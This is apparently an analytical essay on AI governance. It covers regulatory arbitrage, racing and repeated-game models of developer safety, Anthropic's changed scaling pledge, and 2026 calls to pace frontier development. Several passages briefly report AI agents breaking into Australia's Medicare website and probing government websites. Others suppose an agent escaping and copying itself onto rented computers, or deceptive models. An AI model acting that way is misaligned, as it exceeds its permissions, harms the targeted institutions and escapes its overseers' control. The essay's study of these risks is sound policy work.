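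Training abroad gets around laws that depend on where training happens. The photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in London for training an image generator on its pictures, but dropped that claim in 2025 because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. According to press reports, Chinese companies have trained models in South-East Asian data centres to use American chips that export controls keep out of China. The EU's AI Act makes training abroad less useful for avoiding copyright law, because any provider of a general-purpose model on the EU market must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, wherever it trained the model.

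A developer can also withhold a product from a strict market, which avoids rules that apply to products on sale but loses the customers. Withholding may not avoid the AI Act, however. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that the Act may still cover models a company uses only internally, which would matter for cases like the Hugging Face attack.

Regulators have a harder time when a company releases a model's weights outside their jurisdiction. TechRepublic's *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts* reports that Meta released its Llama 4 models everywhere except Europe. Meta's licence forbids companies and individuals based in the EU to use the models directly, but it does not stop a criminal from downloading a copy. A European regulator may then face the risk of misuse with little leverage over the company that released the model.

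A developer can threaten to leave a jurisdiction at little risk to itself. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act. Within days he said it had no plans to leave. In 2024 OpenAI's Jason Kwon warned that Scott Wiener's first AI safety bill would drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Wiener replied that the bill covered companies that did business in California wherever they had their headquarters, so moving would not have exempted them.

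There is no well-documented case of a frontier developer moving its headquarters to escape a safety law, but Uber's cars and the training runs in South-East Asia show that companies do move activities when moving is cheap enough. A United Nations University article on "AI governance arbitrage" goes well beyond the evidence when it claims that the pace of innovation now depends more on navigating regulatory gaps than on technological breakthroughs.

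### A model of one state's choice

A simple model with invented numbers shows how much depends on where the harm falls. Suppose a state chooses how strict to make an AI rule and calls the strictness *x*. Each unit of strictness prevents harm worth *h*, and a share *s* of that harm would have fallen on the state's own residents. The cost of strictness is *c*·*x*²/2, so each further step costs more than the last. The state counts only its own residents and therefore maximises

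*s*·*h*·*x* − *c*·*x*²/2

The state stops tightening its rules when a little more strictness would cost as much as it saves at home. At that point *s*·*h* = *c*·*x*, so the state chooses *x* = *s*·*h*/*c*. If all the affected states decided together, they would count all the harm and choose *x* = *h*/*c*.

If *h* = 1 and *c* = 1.25, the joint optimum is 0.8. A state that suffers 90% of the harm chooses 0.72, which is close to the optimum, but a state that suffers 20% chooses only 0.16.

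If strict rules also drive away business, at a cost to the state of *r*·*x*, the state chooses (*s*·*h* − *r*)/*c*. The joint optimum stays at 0.8, because other states gain the business that this one loses. With *r* = 0.1, the two choices fall to 0.64 and 0.08. If other states respond by loosening their own rules, businesses have more reason to leave, and *r* may rise to 0.2. The table gives the strictness each state chooses, then the share of the maximum total net benefit across all states that is lost through that choice.

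| Cost of lost business | 90% of harm at home | 20% of harm at home |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.72 (1% wasted) | 0.16 (64% wasted) |
| *r* = 0.1 | 0.64 (4% wasted) | 0.08 (81% wasted) |
| *r* = 0.2 | 0.56 (9% wasted) | 0 (all wasted) |

A treaty on how strict rules must be would add little when harm is mostly local, because national rules then fall only slightly short of the best rules, even under competitive pressure. If most of the harm falls abroad, a state sets a poor rule even when no company can move, and a race to the bottom can remove the rule altogether.

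A government acts on what it believes about *r*, so a convincing threat to leave weakens its rule as much as a real risk would. The model also assumes that the rule still prevents harm after some business has left. If a developer moves abroad and causes the same harm from there, the strict state loses the business and gains no protection.

### Where the harm from AI falls

Narayanan and Kapoor write that failing to regulate the adoption of AI causes accidents "primarily locally". This is convincing for self-driving cars and hospitals, because crashes and faulty diagnostic tools hurt local people, so *s* is close to 1. The local government can also keep a foreign product off its roads or out of its hospitals.

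For cyberattacks, *s* may be close to zero. When OpenAI's agent broke into Australia's Medicare website, the developer was in California and the victim was the Australian government. An American legislator who counted only harm to Americans would have had almost no reason to prevent that breach.

The share of a rule's benefits that stays in the country also depends on which activity the government regulates. A British rule on how hospitals use AI mainly protects patients in Britain. An American rule on how OpenAI tests its models protects users worldwide, most of whom probably live outside the United States. A government may therefore have good reasons to regulate hospitals strictly but only weak reasons to regulate AI laboratories.

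Open weights have a low *s* for the country where the developer works, because people can misuse them anywhere. Their benefits spread abroad as well, so a government that ignored foreigners could also restrict open weights too much, but the model leaves those benefits out. Nobody could say beforehand which countries would suffer if an agent escaped and copied itself onto rented computers.

Narayanan and Kapoor's claim covers only accidents, so these cases do not refute it. But they count against premise 5 if a supporter of national rules applies it to AI in general.

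### Factories, ships and banks

Economists have spent decades looking for pollution havens, places that attract dirty industry with weak environmental rules. Early studies found little effect, but later ones found some. Arik Levinson and Scott Taylor (2008) examined American trade with Canada and Mexico in 130 industries between 1977 and 1986, and found that net imports rose most in the industries whose pollution-control costs had risen most. Josh Ederington, Levinson and Jenny Minier (2005) found that the industries with the highest pollution-control costs also tend to be the hardest to move, which helps explain why the average effect is small.

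Some battery recycling did move abroad. After the United States tightened its limit on airborne lead in 2009, exports of used batteries to Mexico rose markedly. Shinsuke Tanaka, Kensuke Teshima and Eric Verhoogen found that newborns' health worsened within two miles of Mexican recycling plants, compared with areas slightly farther away. The harm was local to Mexico, where the rules were laxer, but the American rule had moved some of the damage there instead of preventing it.

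Shipowners can change a ship's nationality with paperwork. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands, which accept foreign owners, register more than two fifths of the world's tonnage. Foreign crews and coasts bear much of the harm from substandard ships. The tankers Torrey Canyon and Amoco Cadiz, which polluted the coasts of Cornwall in 1967 and Brittany in 1978, were both registered in Liberia. In the model's terms, the registering state has a low *s* and a high *r*.

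Yet standards at sea did not collapse. In 1982, 14 European maritime authorities agreed to inspect foreign ships in their ports and detain dangerous ones. Shipowners then had a reason to avoid the worst registries, and some registries raised their standards. The political scientist Elizabeth DeSombre describes the outcome as a race to the middle. The authorities controlled access to their ports, much as the EU does with its market, but they could check ships against safety conventions that governments had already negotiated.

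In banking, governments feared a race to the bottom and agreed on a common minimum standard. After the Latin American debt crisis of 1982, American legislators wanted banks to hold more capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses before depositors lose theirs. American banks objected that Japanese competitors with less capital would undercut them. American regulators still raised the minimum in 1985, then agreed on a joint proposal with Britain in 1987. In the Basel accord of 1988, the main banking countries set a minimum of 8% of assets, weighted by risk.

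This history shows that fear of foreign competition led governments to seek an agreement, but not that capital standards were racing to zero, since the United States tightened its own before the accord. The political scientists Thomas Oatley and Robert Nabors argue that the United States mainly wanted to shift costs onto foreign banks, so the accord may not have been a purely cooperative solution. The accord was not a treaty, although more than 100 countries eventually adopted its standard.

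A data centre is nearly as hard to move as a smelter, but a company can change where a finished model runs almost as easily as a shipowner can register a ship in another country. A country should therefore find it easier to regulate the data centres on its territory than to control which models its residents can access.

### How developers have responded to European rules

The best evidence on withheld products is GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, which covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Compared with the United States, the companies delayed or withheld 11% of releases in the EU and 7% in Britain. Meta did so most often, for about 26% of its releases in the EU and 15% in Britain.

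The delays rarely kept Europeans from the best model. The main exception was Claude 3 Opus, whose web version reached the EU 71 days late while the model ranked highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index, though European developers could build applications with it from the start. In the first five months of 2026, the companies did not delay or withhold any public release in either market.

GovAI tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 delays and non-releases mainly to regulation, especially data protection law and its effect on training with personal data. It found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any of them, but the Act's rules for general-purpose models became enforceable only after the study ended. The study relied on public sources for the companies' reasons and did not go through formal peer review. According to CEPA, many European policymakers believe that companies delay products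 to make a political point, while the companies say they are being prudent.

How regulators enforce and explain a law seems to matter as much as its wording. ITPro's *Meta won't release multimodal AI models in Europe* reports that Meta decided to release models that handle images and sound in Britain but not in the EU, although the two have similar data protection law. GovAI thinks the wider difference between them probably arose because EU regulators enforced the law more aggressively and took longer to explain how it applied to language models.

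The gap is larger for some consumer products. Marketplace's *Regulating the tech sector in the AI era* (October 2026) reports that Apple's new Siri, Meta's Muse and OpenAI's assistant dots had launched in the United States but largely not in the EU. A model can be available in Europe while an assistant that reads a person's messages and controls other apps is not, because the assistant raises additional questions about privacy and access for competitors. Earlier products did arrive eventually. TechRepublic reports that Google's AI Overviews arrived after a delay of nine months, at first in only eight EU countries, and Meta's chatbots after 18 months. It also reports that the consumer group BEUC and the privacy group noyb think developers should build products that protect their customers.

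American policy has kept some models from Europe too. Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, waited more than three months for promised access to Mythos. ENISA and Anthropic first disagreed about the terms, and then the White House restricted foreign access. ENISA received Mythos 5 in September, but not the newer Mythos 5.1. European lawmakers could not have solved this by loosening their own rules.

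The developers behind these delays did not relocate. But withholding products from the EU does weaken the Brussels effect, which depends on companies finding the EU market too valuable to leave and separate versions too expensive. Software companies can switch features on or off by country at little cost, at least after a model is trained.

Privacy rules have nevertheless spread. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) finds that AI companies around the world still use the terms of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation in their privacy policies. The AI Act had left "only faint traces" in these policies, and only the French company Mistral referred to it explicitly. But privacy policies are poor evidence of the effects of safety rules, and the study predates the Act's main enforcement powers. Since August, the European Commission has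 been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). These powers give companies more reason either to comply or to stay out of the EU market.

### Competitiveness as a reason for weaker rules

Governments cite competition when they loosen AI rules. In January 2025 President Trump revoked his predecessor's order on AI safety and issued one called "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". The European Commission presented its later changes to the AI Act as part of a programme to simplify EU law and make European firms more competitive.

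McBride and Thierer (2025) make the American version of the argument in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*. They expect rivals to use any new limits on American AI to catch up or pull ahead, and they regard the American lead as essential to national security. They are arguing against international agreements, but the same reasoning applies to strict domestic rules. If every leading government accepts it, each may keep weaker rules than it would choose if it could rely on the others to regulate too.

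Politicians may cite foreign competition to persuade voters when the real cause of weaker rules is lobbying at home, so their stated reasons do not prove that there is a race. The EU postponed its high-risk rules partly because technical standards were not ready, which would have been a problem even without American competition. It also began to enforce other parts of the Act. Ekonomist's *AB güvenlik standartlarından taviz vermiyor* reports that the Commission had sent its first requests for information by September 2026. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the EU wanted the newest models but would not compromise on safety.

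Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that it was not clear whether talk of an arms race had slowed AI regulation in either the United States or China. The White House has since intervened against state bills, which makes the American evidence less reassuring. A study described in the University of Exeter's *EU’s AI “guardrails” cannot absorb rapid changes in technology, study warns* calls the EU's recent changes a "partial retreat". It argues that years of negotiation produced rules that are hard to adjust but not hard to remove. If so, competitive pressure may lead governments to drop rules they could have improved.

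Governments might respond by aligning their rules, but this has limits. *AI regulation* (Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, 2025) argues that governments and companies face a trade-off between the risk of arbitrage and the risk of fragmented rules. Countries with similar interests may form clubs with common rules, but high stakes and conflicting interests will push them towards isolation.

### Anthropic's changed pledge

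Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its pledge to pause is the best-documented case of an AI company changing a safety promise because of competitors. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, introduced in 2023, the company had promised to pause development and deployment if a model became too dangerous for the safeguards in place. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February, replaced that promise with plans that Anthropic would follow on its own and more demanding recommendations for the whole industry.

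Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives a collective-action problem as the reason. If one company paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". According to the policy, this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for. In a separate announcement, Anthropic (2026) said that tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that government action had been slow, and that the strictest safeguards would be very hard for one company to meet alone.

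Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. One is when its own safeguards are inadequate and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The other is when all competitors with such models have strong safeguards that Anthropic has not yet matched. Neither promise covers the more difficult case of a careless competitor that is close behind.

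In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund point out that the old pledge was weaker than it looked, because a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if competitors did not have equivalent ones. The new version left existing safeguards in place and added regular public reports on risk. Williams and Freund consider the collective-action problem real, but worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. They add that if Anthropic believes its own argument, it should campaign harder for regulation.

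A company has an interest in blaming competitors for a promise it no longer wants to keep, so its explanation warrants some caution. But the change is at least evidence that a voluntary pledge gives little assurance once a company could lose its position by keeping it. Companies do sometimes accept that risk, as OpenAI did when it slowed some training after the Hugging Face attack, though the attack had already drawn public attention by then.

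This is a race among developers, and several of Anthropic's main competitors are also American. Congress could bind all the American developers with one law, so the case supports national regulation before a treaty. But an American law would not directly bind a Chinese laboratory that sells nothing in the United States. In its policy, Anthropic asks countries that regulate frontier developers to harmonise their rules and standards of evidence, to avoid a race to the bottom.

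The same policy had earlier helped raise standards. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have adopted similar frameworks since Anthropic published its own in September 2023, and say that these frameworks became a basis for the laws in California, New York and the EU. This happened without a treaty. But Anthropic could put its existing safeguards in place at a reasonable cost, and it warns that those needed for more capable models might be impossible without collective action.

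## Whether slow progress with many developers makes cooperation harder

Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause because it feared that the least careful developers would set the pace. Critics of postponing treaties can turn this reasoning into a general argument in which slow progress is part of the problem:

- Slow progress gives followers time to catch up with the leader.
- Several developers, in more than one country, therefore work near the frontier at once.
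- Everyone's safety depends on the least careful of them.
- Each developer gains by taking less care than its rivals.
- No state's rules bind all of them.

If all of this is true, slow progress creates a collective-action problem among states that no government can solve by improving its own laws.

Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that a fast takeoff could let one project pull far ahead of the rest, whereas a slow one would probably leave several projects competing. A lag of a given length also matters less when progress is slow. If METR's time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, a developer six months behind the leader can handle tasks about a third as long as the leader can. If it doubles every seven months, that developer can handle tasks more than half as long.

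But the frontier was crowded in 2026 even though capability was growing fast. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as writing that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Followers can evidently keep up with fast progress if they can copy methods, hire staff and obtain chips quickly enough. A crowded frontier therefore doesn't require slow progress, and the speed of progress may matter more for how rivals behave once they are close together.

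### Weakest links, combined efforts and best efforts

Safety depends on the least careful developer for some dangers but not for others. The economist Scott Barrett, in *Why cooperate?* (2007), drew a similar distinction among global public goods, which benefit every country whether or not it helped to provide them. One country, or a small group, can supply a "single best effort" good, such as deflecting an asteroid. An "aggregate effort" good, such as limiting climate change, depends on what all countries do together. A "weakest link" good depends on the country that does least. Eradicating polio is an example, because the virus can spread again from the last country where it circulates.

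Keeping dangerous model weights off the internet is a weakest-link problem. If five developers each have a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, and one of them publishes its weights, the other four achieve almost nothing by withholding theirs. Theft is similar, because a thief only needs to break into the worst-guarded laboratory.

Accidents during training fit the aggregate type better. Suppose five developers each run an independent 1% risk of losing control of a model in a given year. The chance that at least one of them does is about 4.9%. If one developer eliminates its own risk, the total falls to 3.9%, so its precautions help even if no other developer adopts them. But if one reckless developer runs a 10% risk while the other four stay at 1%, the total rises to 13.5%, and most of it comes from that developer.

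Safety research can be a best-effort good. If one laboratory finds a reliable way to detect deceptive models and publishes it, every developer can use it. Slow progress gives researchers longer to find such a method. But developers still have to adopt it, and one that doesn't may become the weakest link.

Barrett treats mutual restraint, in which states agree on what not to do, as a separate problem, and slowing AI development is an example of it. Lecture slides on his later paper *Coordination vs. Voluntarism and Enforcement in Sustaining International Environmental Cooperation* (2021) summarise his view that states struggle to enforce cooperation but find it relatively easy to coordinate. Governments need only coordinate to share a definition of an AI incident, since none gains much by using a different one. But if they promise to train more slowly, each gains by breaking the promise while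 the others keep it, so the promise needs enforcement.

### A race with one prize

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a well-known formal argument that rivals will take fewer precautions. In its model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and *µ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins.

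The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 1 − *e* if another team's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues call *e* enmity. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when it is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*, and winning is worth *s*·*e* more to it than losing. The extra risk of disaster matters only if the team wins, so it costs *ε*/*n*. The team has no reason to change its safety level when the gain equals the cost:

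*s*·*e*/*µ* = 1/*n*, so *s* = *µ*/(*e*·*n*)

Teams choose complete safety if this formula gives a number above 1. Extra teams raise the danger because each team gains as much as before from taking less care, but is more likely to lose and so has less reason to worry about what its own AI would do.

When every team knows every capability, the outcome depends on the gap between the two strongest teams. The leader chooses a safety level equal to that gap divided by *e*, capped at 1, because a more careful leader could tempt the second team to cut its precautions and overtake. Adding teams narrows the average gap, from *µ*/3 with two teams to *µ*/6 with five. The table gives the probability of disaster that the formulas imply when *µ* = 1.

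| Enmity | Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Everyone knows all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 60% | 67% |

Knowing rivals' capabilities is dangerous here because a leader that knows a rival is close behind will cut its precautions to stay ahead. Extra teams can raise the risk of disaster, but they lower it if each team knows only its own capability and capability affects who wins much more than precautions do. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

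The model describes a single race in which teams choose their safety level once, cannot make agreements and never meet again. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that the model also assumes a disaster affects all teams equally. A developer that expected to escape most of the damage would take even less care. *To regulate or not* (2019) instead assumes that only the developers who skip precautions bear the risk, so its model leaves out the harm to others that might justify an agreement between states.

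The counterargument combines the many developers expected under slow progress with a single prize, which is much more plausible under a fast takeoff. If AI improves over decades, the company that leads this year may get a few months of better sales, then face the same rivals next year.

Developers may race even while progress is slow if they wrongly expect a fast takeoff to give the winner a large advantage. In the model of *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a large enough advantage for the winner makes players race however bad the shared catastrophe would be, and a mistaken belief in such an advantage could have the same effect.

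### When rivals meet repeatedly

Slow progress can also help cooperation, because it makes a short lead less valuable and lets rivals deal with each other many times. Barrett (1999) explains that in a prisoner's dilemma played only once, the parties defeat the common good by pursuing their own interests. Repetition changes the incentives, since a party that cheats now can lose the other's cooperation later.

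Suppose two developers agree to complete certain safety tests before each release. In each round, a developer gets *R* if both keep the agreement, *P* if both cheat, and *T* if it cheats while the other complies. It values a payoff in the next round at a fraction *δ* of the same payoff now. If both comply forever, each gets a total of *R*/(1 − *δ*). If one cheats and the other responds by never cooperating again, the cheat gets *T* once and *P* in every later round, for a total of *T* + *δP*/(1 − *δ*). Complying is at least as good as cheating if

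*δ* ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*)

With payoffs of 5 for cheating, 3 for cooperation and 1 for mutual cheating, the threshold is 0.5. If a lead is worth less and the payoff for cheating is only 3.5, the threshold falls to 0.2. Even fairly impatient developers would then keep the agreement.

Slow detection makes cooperation harder. If the other developer notices the cheating only after *k* rounds, the cheat gets *T* in each of those rounds, and *δ*ᵏ rather than *δ* must reach the threshold. With *k* = 3 and *T* = 5, *δ* must be about 0.79. With *T* = 3.5, it needs to be only about 0.58, so a less valuable lead offsets much of the effect of the delay.

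The speed of progress also affects how many model generations appear before rivals detect cheating. Suppose rivals need six months to discover a secret training run. If a new generation appears every three months, the cheat can stay ahead for two generations, but if one appears every two years, rivals will probably discover the run before it makes much difference.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches similar conclusions in a model without fixed rounds. Two firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a constant speed. Disaster becomes possible when the leading firm's capability exceeds what safety research can handle, and a disaster would end both firms' profits. If the risk is low, both firms race. If it is high enough, self-interest can lead them to match the pace of safety research, and racing by both firms is no longer stable. At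 intermediate levels of risk, both outcomes are stable. The firms would prefer the slower pace, but neither can bring it about by slowing down alone.

In this model, slow capability progress helps if safety research does not slow down too. A simple version assumes constant risk above the safety limit and uses profit figures from the paper's examples. When safety research moves at half the firms' top speed, firms can sustain the slower pace if the rate of disaster is at least 0.5. At nine tenths of the top speed, a rate of 0.1 is enough. However, the model takes the speed of safety research as given. If safety researchers need more capable models to make progress, slower capability growth may slow their work too.

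A firm that secretly speeds up can build a lasting lead before its rival finds out, so a long gap between developing a model and releasing it makes the slower pace harder to sustain. Fudenberg and Koh suggest embedded evaluators, outsiders who track a company's internal research, as one way to detect a speed-up sooner.

Armstrong and colleagues find that information raises the danger, but the two models concern different kinds of information. A developer in a single race has a reason to take less care when it learns that a rival is close, whereas in repeated dealings it can learn that a rival has kept its promise, which gives it a reason to keep its own.

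More transparency doesn't always help. Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026) models firms that decide when to stop development permanently. If the firms observe each other perfectly, they all stop by a definite point, even if there are more than two of them. If detection is slow or trust is low, they may race until a disaster is certain. But a moderate improvement in detection can make matters worse at first, because each firm may then wait for confirmation that its rival has stopped.

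The number of developers matters more when trust is imperfect. Suppose each developer independently has a 90% chance of being patient enough to keep an agreement. The chance that all of them keep it is 81% with two developers, 59% with five and 35% with ten. One cheat can ruin an agreement against a weakest-link danger, but an agreement against an aggregate danger may still prevent most of the harm if nine out of ten developers keep it.

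Cross-border harm weakens cooperation at any speed of AI progress, because a state that escapes most of the damage loses less from mutual cheating. If this raises the payoff from mutual cheating from 1 to 2.5, the threshold for cooperation with *T* = 5 rises from 0.5 to 0.8. Slow progress therefore helps cooperation most when a few developers expect to compete for years, a lead brings only ordinary profits, and rivals can see what the others are training. It hurts cooperation when it mainly brings in more developers, and when any one of them could cause most of the harm, particularly in other countries.

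### Calls for pacing in 2026

Leading developers have said they would prefer to slow down together. According to *Racing to Ruin*, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in January 2026 that he would probably support a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. In June, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Anthropic wanted the world to have the option of slowing or pausing development, while OpenAI argued that democratic governments should set the rules.

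In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, whose signature count later rose from 1,171 to 1,386. The letter describes intense pressure on each company and country not to slow down alone. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing AI research. They did not ask for an immediate pause, but their request goes beyond domestic law.

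OpenAI backed the letter. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes the company's statement that the world may at some point need to pace AI development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the Hugging Face attack had shaken Sam Altman, who said that society might need time to strengthen its defences against new capabilities.

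OpenAI also suspended one kind of training for two weeks in August and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). In September it paused training of its latest models after disclosing that its agents had probed government websites, as the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models* (2026). The August and September pauses both followed incidents involving OpenAI's own agents. A company has good reasons to stop after such an incident even if its competitors carry on, so these pauses are weak evidence that rivals can cooperate.

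*Coordinated Pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, had earlier proposed linking developers' decisions. If a model failed tests for dangerous capabilities, its developer would pause certain work, and other developers would learn of the failure and pause too. In 2026, by contrast, OpenAI and Anthropic each decided alone when to stop and resume.

On 12 September, Amodei called for coordinated pacing in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. But Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed to Meta's own delay of a model, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Zuckerberg is right if each developer can be trusted to judge its own risks,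 but otherwise one large company outside an agreement could be enough to defeat it.

*AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists domestic and global competition, the profit motive and resistance from President Trump as obstacles. Anthropic and OpenAI were then preparing to sell shares to the public, although OpenAI said it would not do so that year. Going public may make a lead more valuable to a company, since investors can move their money to a faster-growing competitor.

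Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November. Eleven days later, Amodei announced that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of engineers from capability work to safety-related teams and was moving more than 100 other employees. Smaller research projects continued, and Amodei said no incident had caused the delay.

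Six weeks is a substantial delay if rivals are only a few months behind. At METR's latest doubling time, a competitor's time horizon would grow by about 30% in that period. The delay is better evidence than OpenAI's pauses that a company will accept some disadvantage without an accident forcing it to, though continuing research reduces that disadvantage.

*Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the blog Tech Trenches, objects that outsiders cannot verify the delay, because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule and Anthropic alone decides when to resume. Anthropic kept releasing products, and its shares rose about 7% on the day of the announcement, though index funds were also buying them. The post accepts that Anthropic probably did delay something, since the company said so in its prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk. But competitors can't base an agreement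 on a delay they can't check, which corresponds to a large *k* in the repeated game.

Embedded evaluators could reduce that delay. Anthropic committed to them in September, and OpenAI promised to do the same. METR's investigation of Anthropic suggests this can work, but rivals would have to trust the evaluator's judgement because Anthropic redacted much of the evidence.

Amodei now wants Congress to require such evaluators, along with risk assessments and independent audits. He also proposes that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes one of Amodei's principles as a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence.

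Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, notes that eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, the laboratories had signed a voluntary agreement at the White House but faced no new laws. David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" because small companies, unlike large ones, cannot absorb the fixed costs of compliance.

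Sacks identifies a real trade-off. Rules with high fixed costs may reduce the number of developers, which would usually lower the danger in Armstrong and colleagues' model. But Narayanan and Kapoor want more competition between developers, so that a flaw in one AI model does less damage. A rule that covered only the most capable AI models would exempt most small developers, but it would not cover dangerous uses of smaller models.

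Congress could bind the American developers with one law, so the premise that no state's rules bind every developer applies mainly to China for now. How much this matters depends on how long a slowdown has to last. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. He reads Amodei as believing that a domestic slowdown could be enough, although Amodei does not explicitly say so.

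Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the size of the risk depends heavily on how developers build AI and how societies govern it. He also rejects a complete halt, partly because he fears authoritarian states would then build powerful AI first.

Suppose American law delayed each generation of models by 60 to 90 days, two generations appeared each year, and Chinese developers did not slow down. American companies would lose four to six months of their lead every year, so a lead of 6 to 12 months would last between one and three years. The real loss would probably be smaller, because developers could continue some work on the next model during the wait. American law might give researchers enough time if they need only a year or two more to make much more capable AI safe, but if they need ten, Chinese developers would catch up long before they finished.

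## Whether binding international rules would be premature

Even if governments will eventually need a binding agreement on AI, they may do better to wait before signing one. According to Premise 6, early global rules would contain errors that are hard to undo, and delay would do little harm. The strength of these reasons depends on how the benefit of waiting compares with the harm.

### A test of prematurity

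If governments wait to agree on a treaty, they learn more and can write better rules. But waiting also allows harm that an earlier treaty would have prevented, and agreement may be harder to reach later. A treaty is premature only if the expected gain from better rules exceeds the expected harm during the delay plus the expected loss from a lower chance of agreement.

Some invented numbers show how easily the answer changes. Suppose AI will cause $10 billion of cross-border harm a year for the next 25 years. A treaty signed now would prevent 60% of the harm, after subtracting the value of any useful AI it blocks. In five years, governments would know enough to prevent 80%. They have a 50% chance of agreeing if they try now and a 40% chance if they wait.

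On average, trying now prevents 0.5 × 0.6 × $250 billion, or $75 billion, of harm. Waiting leaves only 20 years, so it prevents 0.4 × 0.8 × $200 billion, or $64 billion. The first row of the table breaks down this $11 billion difference, and each of the other rows changes one assumption. All figures in the table are in billions of dollars.

| Assumption | Gain from better rules | Harm during the delay | Loss from a lower chance of agreement | Net result of waiting |
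|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 16 | 15 | 12 | −11 |
| The chance of agreement stays at 50% | 20 | 15 | 0 | +5 |
| Harm is only $2 billion a year for the first five years | 16 | 3 | 12 | +1 |

A change of ten percentage points in the chance of agreement changes whether waiting is better than trying now, and nobody can forecast diplomacy that precisely. Slow AI progress mainly reduces the harm during the delay. In the last row, that reduction is just enough to make waiting better, but if the later chance of agreement were 35% instead of 40%, trying now would be better by $7 billion. Supporters of waiting therefore need to estimate the chance of agreement as well as the pace of AI progress.

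The example assumes that even a flawed treaty does more good than harm. If an early treaty blocked useful AI worth more than the harm it prevented, governments should wait, whatever the other numbers were. But the example also treats every dollar of harm alike, which understates how bad delay would be if some of the harm is irreversible.

The chance of international agreement could fall or rise over time. It could fall if governments develop diverging policies that they cannot rescind without political damage. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, a 2020 proposal, recommends involving governments early, before this happens. The proposal would begin with recommendations and standards and leave open whether to formalise them later. The chance of agreement could rise if, for example, a disaster frightened governments or national regulators gained experience that they could bring to the talks.

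### Why some writers want to wait

Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, argues in her Foreign Affairs essay *The Premature Quest for International AI Cooperation* that national law must come first. The essay followed a burst of diplomacy in late 2023. According to OODA Loop's extract from it, the G7 had published a nonbinding code of conduct for AI developers, and 28 countries had pledged at a British summit to cooperate on AI's risks. One good practical reason to start with national law is that treaties reach companies through it, so a government without an AI regulator has little means of keeping its promises. But a government can also create a regulator because a treaty requires it.

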